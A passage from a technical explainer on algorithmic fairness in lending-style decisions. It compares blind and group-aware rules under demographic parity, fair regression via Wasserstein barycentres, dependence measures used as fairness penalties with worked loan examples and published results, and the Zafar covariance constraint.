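| Band | η(x) − 1/2 | P(S = A \| x) − 1/2 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |

At λ = 4/3, equivalent to the weight of 2/3 on the gap in the last section, bands 1 and 4 are both tied. The lender can approve everyone or only bands 2 and 3. Each option gives equal selection rates and an error of 47.5%. The second option refuses 50 people who repay nine times in ten and lends to 50 who repay four times in ten, because band 1 is mostly A and the rule can use only the band. It also refuses the ten members of B in band 1, who are the strongest applicants in the group that the requirement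 should help.

If the lender can fund only 100 loans, it can't break the tie by approving everyone, and approving only the middle bands is the single most accurate blind rule with equal selection rates. A rule that uses S could give the same 100 loans to the 50 applicants in each group most likely to repay, for an error of 28.5%.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, made this objection to all methods that use S in training but not at decision time. They argued that for any blind rule, a second rule can approve the same number of people in each group but choose those most likely to have the favourable outcome given everything known, including S. The second rule leaves the gap unchanged and is at least as accurate.

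They illustrated the harm with simulated hiring data in which past employers had hired on experience alone. Women had 5 years of experience on average and men had 11, and women had longer hair on average. A blind method by Zafar and colleagues nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

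The hair example was constructed to make the point, so their test on real applications is more informative. They took about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science, where men and women had nearly equal admission rates, and introduced bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The blind method changed 43 test applicants from admitted to rejected, 5 of them women. It could raise the ratio of admission rates only from 71.4%, the ratio without correction, to 77.6%. Group thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% when accuracy fell by less than one further percentage point.

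Across five public datasets, the blind method raised the ratio in three and lowered it in two. At the same accuracy, setting a separate threshold for each group brought the ratio to about 100% in four datasets and to 53% in the fifth, which concerned income. Part of the difference arises because this particular blind method optimises an approximation of the gap. The theorem covers all blind rules but doesn't quantify the loss.

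Menon and Williamson show that the loss in accuracy comes entirely from the applicants whose decisions change, and that each contributes in proportion to the distance of η(x) from the threshold. The loss is large for a blind rule when the features that best predict the outcome also best predict the group. The loan example is an extreme case, since the band is the only feature and ranks applicants the same way for both. If repayment and group membership were unrelated given the features, a blind rule might produce no gap between the groups.

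Lipton and colleagues point out that this gives a lender an odd incentive to collect features that reveal the group but have no bearing on repayment. A feature that identified the group perfectly would let the nominally blind rule reproduce the group thresholds, and the error at exact parity would fall from 47.5% to 27.5%.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the objection to the effects of deployment. In graduate admissions, a blind rule can reach parity by favouring applicants in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human–computer interaction, over applicants in fields such as machine learning. Women applying to the male-dominated field then face a higher admission standard, which reinforces the imbalance.

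The best defence of blind rules is legal. Lipton and colleagues grant that designing a group-blind test in advance fits the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about promotion exams for firefighters, and that some people regard separate thresholds as discrimination. They also concede that the optimality of thresholds assumes accurate probabilities, which are hard to estimate for a group with little or unrepresentative data. These points do not rebut the mathematics, but someone who thinks it wrong to use S in a decision can accept the lower accuracy on principle. The belief that a blind rule under a parity bound avoids treating the groups differently is harder to defend, because the rule closes the gap by responding to signs of group membership.

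### Using the formula, and extending it

To apply the formula, Menon and Williamson estimate η(x) and P(S = A | x) with two separate logistic regressions and insert the estimates into the rule. Changing λ then requires no retraining, unlike with penalties or bounds applied during training. On a German credit dataset, with age over 25 as the protected attribute, this method was generally competitive with that of Zafar and colleagues and more accurate at the strictest fairness levels. However, the guarantee of optimality depends on the accuracy of both estimates, and it applies to unrestricted rules. If the lender must use a scorecard with few features or a linear model, the best rule of that kind may differ from the one the formula gives.

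One can also build the correction into training. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) does this for several protected attributes at once by giving each training case its own costs. If the corrected threshold for an applicant is t(x), approving a bad loan costs t(x) and refusing a good one costs 1 − t(x). An ordinary cost-sensitive learner that minimises the total cost over all possible rules finds the optimal fair rule.

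With more than two possible decisions, such as a full loan, a smaller loan or a refusal, a single threshold no longer suffices. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive the blind rule for this case. Each class i gets the score

βᵢ(x) = P(Y = i | x) + Σₛ λᵢₛ (1 − P(S = s | x) / P(S = s)),

and the rule picks the class with the highest score, using a lottery where scores tie. There is now one price for each combination of class and group, because the rate at which each group receives each decision must stay close to the overall rate. The prices may be positive or negative.

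Finding the right probabilities for breaking ties is awkward in practice, so Zhang and colleagues add a small reward for randomness to the objective. The optimal rule then chooses class i with probability proportional to exp(βᵢ(x)/τ). This makes the optimisation smooth, but it also adds some randomness to every decision. Two applicants with identical features can get different answers even when one class is clearly best, and τ controls how often this happens.

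### The price of parity for numerical predictions

A lender may want the probability of repayment itself, for instance to set an interest rate. The natural requirement is then strong demographic parity, which covers the whole distribution of predictions. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) proved a geometric description of the most accurate prediction that satisfies it, for squared error and with S available.

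The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two distributions of numbers is the average squared difference between their values at the same rank, so the median of one is compared with the median of the other. The barycentre of the groups' distributions is the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to them, weighted by group size. Its value at each rank is the average of the groups' values at that rank, with the same weights.

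By the theorem, the best exactly fair prediction has the barycentre as its distribution in every group, and its extra squared error equals the weighted average distance to the barycentre. A person's fair prediction is the average, weighted by group size, of the predictions at their within-group rank in every group. Suppose a model predicts a market salary of 40,000 for a woman at the 60th percentile among women, and 50,000 for a man at the 60th percentile among men. If the groups are equally large, the fair prediction for both is 45,000.

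In the loan example, the median applicant has a predicted probability of 0.7 in group A and 0.4 in group B, so both get 0.55. The theorem assumes continuous distributions, so applicants in the same band must be ranked at random. The squared difference between the two groups' predictions at the same rank averages 0.105. With two equal groups, exact parity adds a quarter of that, or 0.026, to the best predictor's squared error of 0.158. Predicting the overall repayment rate of 52.5% for everyone would add 0.092.

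The weights need not be proportional to group size. Chzhen and Schreuder point out that with proportional weights, the minority's predictions move most of the way towards the majority's. With equal weights, the two groups' predictions meet halfway, and with inverse weights, the majority's move most of the way. Proportional weights also leave the average prediction unchanged, so an employer could use them to equalise salaries between groups without increasing the wage bill.

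### Partial movement, and who moves

Chzhen and Schreuder's relaxed predictor moves every prediction the same fraction of the way to the barycentre, so it preserves the order of people within each group at every level of fairness, whereas blind classification can destroy that order. Moving predictions proportionally is only one way to reduce the difference between groups. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) derive the optimal prediction under a hard bound on three summaries of the gaps between ranks.

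A bound on the average gap (the Wasserstein-1 distance) subtracts the same amount from the gap at every rank and sets gaps smaller than that amount to zero. A bound on the root-mean-square gap (Wasserstein-2) multiplies every gap by the same factor, as in Chzhen and Schreuder's solution. A bound on the largest gap (Wasserstein-∞) reduces larger gaps to the bound and leaves the rest unchanged. In each case, the average of the two groups' predictions at every rank stays the same.

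The table applies each bound to the loan example, set to half of the original value.

| Rank in group, from the top | Prediction, A | Prediction, B | Gap | Average gap halved | Root-mean-square gap halved | Largest gap halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–30% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 30–40% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 40–60% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
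| 60–70% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 70–90% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 90–100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the price of exact parity | | | | 22% | 25% | 12% |

The bottom row can't be used to rank the methods, because each one halves a different quantity. The columns show that the methods also benefit different people. Under the bound on the average, a gap of 0.43 remains at the ranks where the groups differ most. Under the bound on the largest gap, people at those ranks gain the most, and most other applicants see no change. With more than two groups, the bound on the largest gap can still be met simply, by choosing an interval of width ε at each rank and moving any group's prediction that lies outside it to the nearest end.

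Generali Lince and colleagues find a sharper contrast when they penalise unfairness instead of bounding it. They compare the squared Wasserstein-2 distance with total variation, which is the share of people whose predictions don't match anyone's in the other group. Reducing a difference from 0.3 to 0.1 doesn't lower total variation, because the predictions still differ. The optimal rule under total variation therefore makes predictions equal where this loses little accuracy and leaves the others unchanged. They call the Wasserstein approach egalitarian, because everyone shares the adjustment. They call the total variation approach sufficientarian, because it equalises predictions fully for as many people as possible without losing too much accuracy and allows large differences for the rest.

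In their experiments on the grades of about 20,600 law students and the crime rates of 1,994 American communities, the Wasserstein penalty gave better trade-offs even when they measured unfairness by total variation. The total variation penalty should do at least as well on its own measure if the distributions are known exactly. It probably did worse here because an all-or-nothing rule is harder to estimate from limited data.

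### Numerical predictions without S

The same paper extends these solutions to predictions that may not use S, building on a 2024 result by Vincent Divol and Solenne Gaucher for exact parity. The optimal prediction depends on two numbers: the best unrestricted prediction, and

Δ(x) = P(S = A | x)/P(S = A) − P(S = B | x)/P(S = B),

which measures how strongly the features point to one group. People with Δ(x) = 0 keep their original prediction. The method pairs each remaining person whose features point to A with one whose features point to B and moves the two predictions towards each other. Within a pair, the person whose features are more revealing moves further.

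For the lender, the most accurate blind prediction under exact parity assigns a repayment probability of 0.50 to the strongest and weakest applicants (bands 1 and 4) and 0.55 to everyone else (bands 2 and 3). Its extra squared error is 0.091, which is about three and a half times the extra error when the prediction can use S and almost as large as the extra error from giving everyone the same prediction. The strongest applicants rank below the middle bands for the same reason that band 1 was refused earlier, because the rule can remove the difference between the groups only by erasing the information that separates the bands.

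### Parity only where decisions happen

Even when S is available, equalising the entire distribution may be unnecessary. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, note that pay transparency rules typically concern medians and quartiles, and that lending audits compare approval rates at the cut-offs lenders use. Their constraints require only that each group has the same share of predictions below each of a few chosen values. A lender that approves everyone with a prediction above 0.5 needs parity only at 0.5.

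The optimal prediction trades off squared distance from the original prediction against a penalty for being on one side of each cut-off. People far from a cut-off keep their predictions, and people close to one may move just across it. In the loan example with S, the way to equalise approvals at the 0.5 cut-off with the least added squared error is to raise B's 30 applicants in band 3 from 0.4 to just above 0.5 and lower 10 of A's applicants in band 2 from 0.7 to 0.5. These are the same 40 people whose decisions change under the optimal classifier. This adds 0.0035 to the squared error, about an eighth of what full parity adds.

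The smaller loss of accuracy depends on the cut-off not changing. If the lender later raises it to 0.55, group A still has a selection rate of 60% but B's drops to 30%, because half of B's approved applicants scored just above the old cut-off. Charpentier and colleagues' method can guard against this with more cut-offs, but with enough of them, both the requirement and the loss of accuracy approach those of full parity.

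## Measuring dependence over whole distributions of scores

A lender who wants parity at every cut-off needs a dependence measure δ that compares the two groups' whole score distributions, not just their averages. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.6 approves nobody in A and half of B, and a cut-off of 0.4 approves everyone in A and half of B.

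This cannot happen with yes/no decisions and two groups, because the average of a yes/no decision is the selection rate, and equal selection rates mean independence. Broader measures are useful for scores, for attributes such as age that don't come in groups, and for several attributes at once. The measures below are all zero when the score and the attribute are independent and, with suitable settings, only then. When they are above zero, they can give very different indications of how serious a violation is.

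### Distances between score distributions

Let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of each group with a score of t or less. Two distances compare these curves directly:

Kolmogorov–Smirnov: KS = max over t of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|
Wasserstein-1: W₁ = ∫ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt

The selection rate at cut-off t is 1 − F(t), so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest selection-rate gap at any cut-off. For scores between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the average gap over all cut-offs. In the two-score example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.5 and the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.4. If the lender uses the repayment probabilities of the four bands as scores, the distances are 0.40 and 0.27, respectively.

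The Wasserstein and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances can both be computed from a training batch by sorting each group's scores, which takes on the order of n log n steps for n people. The Wasserstein distance changes smoothly as scores move, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance depends on how many people fall on either side of a cut-off, so it changes in jumps and training needs a smooth surrogate. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is also noisy in small batches. With 32 people from each group and identical score distributions, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.2.

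### Mutual information and its relatives

Mutual information measures how much the score reduces uncertainty about the group:

I(f; S) = Σ p(f, s) log [ p(f, s) / (p(f) p(s)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of score and group. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. In the two-score example the score reveals the group with certainty, so for groups of equal size the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. The lender's bands carry 0.15 bits about the group and its decisions carry 0.12. Applying a cut-off can only lose information, so a bound on the score's mutual information also covers every decision based on that score alone.

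*InfoFair* (2021) restates the standard result that demographic parity is equivalent to zero mutual information between predictions and the protected attribute. Kamishima and colleagues used mutual information in their 2012 "prejudice remover", which *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes as a penalty on logistic regression for a binary protected attribute. *MIFair* (2026) generalises the prejudice remover to more than two outcomes and to combinations of attributes, and estimates the mutual information from small batches.

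Mutual information belongs to the family of f-divergences, which compare the actual joint probabilities with those that independence would imply. For a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0,

D_φ = Σ p(ŷ) p(s) φ( p(ŷ, s) / (p(ŷ) p(s)) ).

Choosing φ(t) = t log t gives mutual information, φ(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation, and φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, use the chi-square form, which one can also write as

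χ² = Σ p(ŷ, s)² / (p(ŷ) p(s)) − 1.

It is 0.16 for the lender's decisions.

These formulas are easy to evaluate on a whole dataset but hard to estimate from small batches. *f-FERM* (Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn, 2023) explains that the penalty is a nonlinear function of proportions, so its average over batches differs from its value on all the data, and the gradients are biased too. The bias can be large. If yes/no decisions are independent of group, the chi-square divergence in random batches of 64 people still averages about 0.016 with two groups and 0.11 with eight. The second figure is more than two-thirds of the value for the lender's plainly unequal decisions.

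Lowy and colleagues remove the bias with an identity. For any a and any positive b,

a²/b = max over w of (2wa − w²b).

They apply this to every term of the chi-square sum, with a = p(ŷ, s)/√p(s) and b = p(ŷ). For fixed values of w, the expression is an average over people, which any random batch estimates without bias. Training alternates between improving the model and improving w. Lowy and colleagues proved that, if the protected attribute is discrete, this procedure converges for any batch size to a point where the objective is locally flat. Baharlouei and colleagues extend the approach to other f-divergences.

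The correction made a practical difference on the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 and sex is the protected attribute. With batches of four people, the chi-square method performed nearly as well as it did on the full dataset. With batches of one, none of the rival methods beat a simple baseline that replaces a random share of predictions with the most common answer. The chi-square method also performed almost as well when Lowy and colleagues hid the sex of 90% of the people in the training data.

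However, both Lowy and colleagues and Baharlouei and colleagues estimate a group's probability of approval by averaging its predicted probabilities. This treats the decision as a lottery that approves each applicant with a probability equal to their score. In the two-score example, the lottery would approve half of each group, so the penalty is zero even though a cut-off of 0.6 approves 0% of one group and 50% of the other. For a yes/no outcome, these penalties therefore constrain only the groups' average scores, despite the general theorem that a penalty of zero means independence. To cover the whole distribution, the developer has to sort the scores into bins or estimate their density.

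### Maximal correlation and adversaries

Ordinary correlation is zero in the two-score example because B's high and low scores cancel out. The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi maximal correlation, or Rényi correlation, prevents this by first transforming both variables in whatever way makes them most correlated:

ρ(f, S) = max over functions a and b of corr(a(f), b(S)).

Here a can be the distance of the score from 0.5, which is 0 for everyone in A and 0.4 for everyone in B, so the maximal correlation is 1. Maximal correlation lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only when the score and the protected attribute are independent. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that it applies to both continuous and discrete data.

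With two groups, the chi-square divergence is the square of the maximal correlation. For the lender's decisions, the divergence is 0.16 and the correlation is 0.40. Lowy and colleagues state the relation without the square, which is false for these values. They are still right that a small chi-square divergence guarantees a small maximal correlation.

When both variables are discrete, ρ follows from a table of joint probabilities by standard matrix algebra. For continuous variables, computing ρ requires a search for the functions a and b. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, train a second neural network to find these functions while the main model learns to make the correlation small. They also try minimising an upper bound based on the chi-square divergence instead. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) tests logistic regression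 on three datasets, covering credit, income and bank marketing. At the same level of fairness, the model lost less accuracy with a maximal-correlation penalty than with a penalty based on ordinary correlation or the kernel measure described below.

The search for a and b is a special case of adversarial training, which usually adds a second network, the adversary, to predict a person's group from the score. The main model minimises its prediction loss minus λ times the adversary's loss, so making the group harder to predict lowers the main model's objective.

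The adversary's loss is an estimate of mutual information. If the adversary outputs probabilities and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true group, then

I(f; S) ≥ H(S) − (adversary's loss),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the group before anyone sees the score, and the two sides are equal for the best possible adversary. For the lender's decisions, the best adversary gives group A a probability of 70% after an approval and 30% after a refusal. Its loss is 0.88 bits and H(S) is 1 bit, which leaves the 0.12 bits found earlier.

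The inequality also shows how adversarial training fails. A weak adversary has a high loss, so the estimate of dependence is too low and the model looks fairer than it is. In the two-score example, a logistic regression that predicts the group from the score can do no better than assign everyone a probability of 50%, because the groups have equal average scores. The estimated dependence would then be zero, although the true value is 1 bit. An adversary with a hidden layer could predict the group perfectly, but larger adversaries are harder to train. *fairret* (2023), which presents a software library of fairness penalties, tried several configurations of one adversarial method and got the most stable results with a single hidden layer of 32 units.

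The adversary's inputs determine the fairness criterion. If the adversary receives only the score, the criterion is demographic parity. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) describes a version in which it also receives whether the customer repaid. The score may then carry no information about the group beyond what repayment carries, which corresponds to equalised odds.

### Comparing people in pairs

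Kernel methods avoid the search by comparing every pair of people in a batch. A common choice, the Gaussian kernel k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/2σ²), is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Let k_AA be its average over pairs within A, k_BB its average within B, and k_AB its average over pairs with one person from each group. If the distributions are the same, all three averages agree. Two measures combine them differently:

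squared maximum mean discrepancy: MMD² = k_AA + k_BB − 2 k_AB
Cauchy–Schwarz divergence: CS = log k_AA + log k_BB − 2 log k_AB

With σ = 0.4, the two-score example gives 1, 0.57 and 0.61 for the three averages, so MMD² is 0.35 and CS is 0.43. With σ = 4, the kernel barely distinguishes scores of 0.1 and 0.9, and MMD² drops to 0.00007. So an MMD² near zero may mean only that the kernel is too wide.

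The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends the idea to any kind of attribute by using one kernel for scores and another for attributes. If K and L are the n × n tables of similarities in score and attribute, *FairSplit* (2026) gives the batch estimate as

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²,

where multiplying by H subtracts row and column averages. The result is large when people with similar attributes also have similar scores. With two groups it is proportional to MMD². Gaussian kernels make it zero only under independence. Linear kernels reduce it to a sum of squared covariances, which is zero in the two-score example.

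Distance covariance replaces similarities with distances and needs no bandwidth. For each pair, let aᵢⱼ be the distance between the two scores and bᵢⱼ the distance between the two attribute values. Subtracting row and column averages and adding back the overall average gives Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ, and

dCov² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ.

It is zero only under independence. In the two-score example, where the ordinary covariance is zero, it is 0.05.

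All of these pairwise measures need on the order of n² operations for n people. A batch of 1,024 people has about a million ordered pairs, which is manageable, but the 45,222 people in the Adult data have about two billion, so in practice developers compute the penalty batch by batch.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, introduced the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence as a fairness penalty. They argue that it gives tighter control than mutual-information-style penalties because it never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard information-theoretic distance between two distributions. They prove this only for bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, and it fails for the lender's decisions, where the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is 0.65 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.34, both with natural logarithms. Even a smaller value would be no great advantage,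 since a larger λ could offset it. Their better argument is that the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence depends on the ratio of the averages and not on their size, so it reacts less to differences in scale between groups.

### Age, and combinations of attributes

A selection-rate gap compares groups, so a continuous attribute such as age must first be divided into bands. This can hide the pattern the developer is looking for. Suppose applicants' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and a lender approves 70% of those between 35 and 65 but only 30% of younger and older people. Applicants under 50 and over 50 both have an approval rate of 50%, and age has no correlation with approval. Dividing applicants at 35 and 65 would reveal a gap of 0.40, but a developer would need to suspect this pattern already to choose those ages.

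Maximal correlation, HSIC and distance covariance can all use exact ages. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) instead uses integral probability metrics. Such a metric takes the average of a function under each of two distributions and finds the largest difference between the averages over all functions in a chosen class. The Wasserstein-1 distance and MMD are special cases. The method averages this distance over the values of the attribute. The paper reports better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness of the model's internal representation than with penalties based on maximal correlation.

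Constraining a measure that detects only a steady rise or fall can leave other forms of dependence in place. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) reorders rankings to remove this one-directional dependence on a continuous attribute. At its strictest setting, distance correlation and HSIC also fell but stayed above zero.

A related problem, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering, arises with several protected attributes. Suppose a lender has four equal groups of applicants, men and women from A and from B. It approves 70% of the men in A and the women in B, and 30% of the others. Men and women are both approved at a rate of 50%, and so are A and B, so the decision is independent of each attribute on its own. Yet the approval rate for women in A is 40 percentage points lower than for women in B.

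Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) compare ways of penalising this dependence with distance covariance in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*. Adding up a separate penalty for each attribute would give zero in this example. Joint distance covariance measures all dependence among the score and the attributes, including dependence between the attributes themselves. If age and ethnicity are related in the population, no model can bring this measure to zero, and a large λ can make training unstable. They instead propose joining the attributes into one list per person and measuring how the score depends on that list. This measure can reach zero, but the distances between lists depend on how the developer scales a year of age against a difference in sex.

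They tested both versions on two datasets. In the COMPAS data, they predicted reoffending, with sex, ethnicity (four categories) and exact age as protected attributes. In data on 100,000 motor insurance policies, they predicted the number of claims, with sex and region (ten categories) as protected attributes that the model could not use as inputs. They chose λ using a separate measure they call Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, as they define it, equals the mutual information between the prediction and the combined attributes, with age in three bands.

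| Data and penalty | Prediction quality | Mutual information | Share of variation in predictions that lies between subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 66.3% correct | 0.188 | 25.0% |
| COMPAS, attributes joined into a list | 63.2% correct | 0.030 | 9.1% |
| Insurance, none | deviance 0.545 | 0.028 | 8.1% |
| Insurance, attributes joined into a list | deviance 0.549 | 0.0018 | 0.6% |
| Insurance, joint distance covariance | deviance 0.554 | 0.0015 | 0.6% |

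Deviance measures error for counts, so lower is better. On the insurance data, the list version removed 94% of the mutual information while increasing deviance by under 1%. Improving fairness increased error more on COMPAS, where the protected attributes explained more of the original predictions. Joint distance covariance kept more accuracy there, with 64.6% of predictions correct, but was slightly less fair. It had been expected to do worse with related attributes. The expected instability was mild and appeared only at λ above 40.

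In the COMPAS results, differences also remained among the youngest and oldest defendants in some subgroups. Only 71 of the about 5,000 people in the training data were over 65, so there were few examples for the penalty to use once those 71 were divided by sex and ethnicity, and no change of formula would fix that. Penalising only the difference between Caucasian and other defendants, as many earlier studies do, left the disparities between men and women and among the other ethnic groups.

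### A bound of 0.10 on what?

Each measure has its own scale, so a value of ε can be interpreted only if we know which measure it bounds. The table gives the value of each measure for the two-score example and for the lender's decisions, first with groups of equal size and then with A making up 10% of applicants. The last column shows the selection-rate gap that a bound of 0.10 allows when the groups are of equal size and half of all applicants are approved.

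| Measure | Two-score example | Lender's decisions | Same approval rates, A only 10% | Gap allowed by ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in averages | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Maximal correlation | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz, no smoothing | infinite | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Chi-square | 1 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
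| Mutual information, in bits | 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Squared distance covariance | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.63 |

A regulator who copied ε = 0.10 from a rule about selection rates into one about mutual information would raise the permitted gap from 10 to 37 percentage points. The measures in the lower half are roughly proportional to the square of the gap when the gap is small, so using them as penalties strongly discourages large gaps but has little effect on small ones.

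No fixed conversion table can solve this, because several measures also depend on group sizes. If A shrinks to 10% of applicants while approval rates stay at 70% for A and 30% for B, the mutual information falls by almost two-thirds. The decision reveals less about the average applicant's group, since most applicants belong to B anyway. The mutual information would be the same if the small group had the low approval rate, so a bound on it would protect a small disadvantaged group less than a large one. For the same reason, Lowy and colleagues' limit on how far any group's approval rate can differ from the overall rate is √χ² divided by the smallest group's share of the population. For the lender with two equal groups, that limit is 0.80, while the actual difference is 0.20.

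Rescaling the measures to run from 0 to 1 does not make their values fully comparable. *Measures of Dependence based on Wasserstein distances* (2025) explains that a raw distance is hard to interpret as an amount of dependence until one divides it by its largest possible value, and that different upper bounds lead to different notions of maximal dependence. In the table, maximal correlation and mutual information both run from 0 to 1 for two equal groups, but the lender is at 40% of the maximum on the first and 12% on the second.

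The penalty weight λ has the same problem. Liu and colleagues searched weights from 0.5 to 4 for the plain gap, from 0.1 to 1,000 for HSIC and from 0.000001 to 150 for the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence. Lee and colleagues suggest starting near the ratio of the unpenalised model's loss to its dependence, which makes the two terms of the objective about equally large. A developer can also train with whichever penalty works best and state the bound in selection rates, which people outside the field can interpret.

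### A comparison on the Adult data

Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network with different penalties and tuned each penalty's weight separately. The table shows their results on the Adult data, again with sex as the protected attribute. The main results are averages over ten runs.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap (points) | Gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
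| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Gap in average scores | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Prejudice remover | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| MMD | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Distance covariance | 82.3% | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| Maximal correlation | 80.1% | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Adversary | 81.6% | 16.3 | 14.2 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The simplest penalties, the gap in average scores and the 2012 prejudice remover, did best on the selection-rate gap, beating newer measures such as the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence. Most penalties made the true positive rates less equal than before, which is unsurprising because demographic parity and equal opportunity are different goals. The adversary reduced accuracy by four points and barely changed the selection-rate gap, and its results varied widely between runs. Maximal correlation has the strongest theoretical guarantee but had the lowest accuracy,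 which Liu and colleagues attribute to the noisy network that estimates it.

The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty was the only one to make both gaps small, and it kept the most accuracy. Each row is a single point on a different trade-off curve, so we can't tell from the table alone which measure is better. Liu and colleagues plot the curves and report that their measure gives the smallest selection-rate gap at most levels of accuracy.

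Their results call for caution because they depend heavily on settings that the choice of divergence does not fix. In one sensitivity test, the bandwidth they recommend, 10, left a selection-rate gap of 20.3 points, more than with no penalty. A bandwidth of 1 gave an accuracy of 24.8%, about what predicting a high income for everybody would give, but in another test the same kernel and bandwidth reached 84.7%, for reasons that are unclear.

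The advantage also shrank with four groups defined by sex and race together. The largest selection-rate gap between any two groups was 24.1 points with the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, 25.5 with the plain gap and 26.2 with HSIC. That test gave every method a penalty weight of 0.5, although HSIC alone had needed a search over weights up to 1,000, so part of the difference may come from the penalties' different units.

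## The covariance constraint for linear and kernel classifiers

The gap in average scores did well against more elaborate measures on the Adult data, but its main advantage is computational. For a linear classifier, a bound on this gap is a linear constraint on the parameters, so training remains a convex problem that standard software can solve to the global optimum. The best-known version is the covariance constraint that Zafar and colleagues proposed in 2017.

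### Why the selection-rate gap gives no gradient

Gradient methods change a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. The selection-rate gap has no such direction where it is flat. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose probability of repaying is above a cut-off t. For any t between 0.4 and 0.7, the lender approves bands 1 and 2, so the gap stays at 0.40 and its slope is zero. At 0.4 and 0.7, the decision for a whole band changes and the gap jumps. With more finely graded scores, the jumps are smaller, but the gap is still flat between them.

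The gap is not convex either. The lender approves everyone at t = 0 and nobody at t = 1, so the gap is zero at both ends, but it is 0.40 halfway between. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint of an interval than at both ends.

The error rate has the same defects, so logistic regression minimises a smooth convex loss instead. Zafar and colleagues likewise replace the fairness requirement with a proxy that is easier to optimise.

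### The constraint

Code S as 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and let s̄ be A's share of the n training cases. A linear classifier has the score f(x) = θᵀx, where x includes a constant 1 so that θ contains the intercept, and it approves when the score is at least zero. The score is proportional to the signed distance between the applicant and the decision boundary, with approved applicants on the positive side. Zafar and colleagues bound the covariance between this score and S:

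Cov(S, f) = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) θᵀxᵢ.

The parameters can be taken out of the sum, which leaves θᵀv with v = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) xᵢ. The vector v depends only on the data, so the developer computes it once, before training. The full problem for logistic regression is

minimise over θ: −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], where pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀxᵢ)),

subject to θᵀv ≤ ε and θᵀv ≥ −ε.

The permitted parameters lie between two parallel planes, so they form a convex set. Zafar and colleagues attribute this to the distance being a convex function of θ, but that justifies only the upper limit. The lower limit also gives a convex set because the distance is linear in θ, whereas a lower limit on a curved convex function generally would not.

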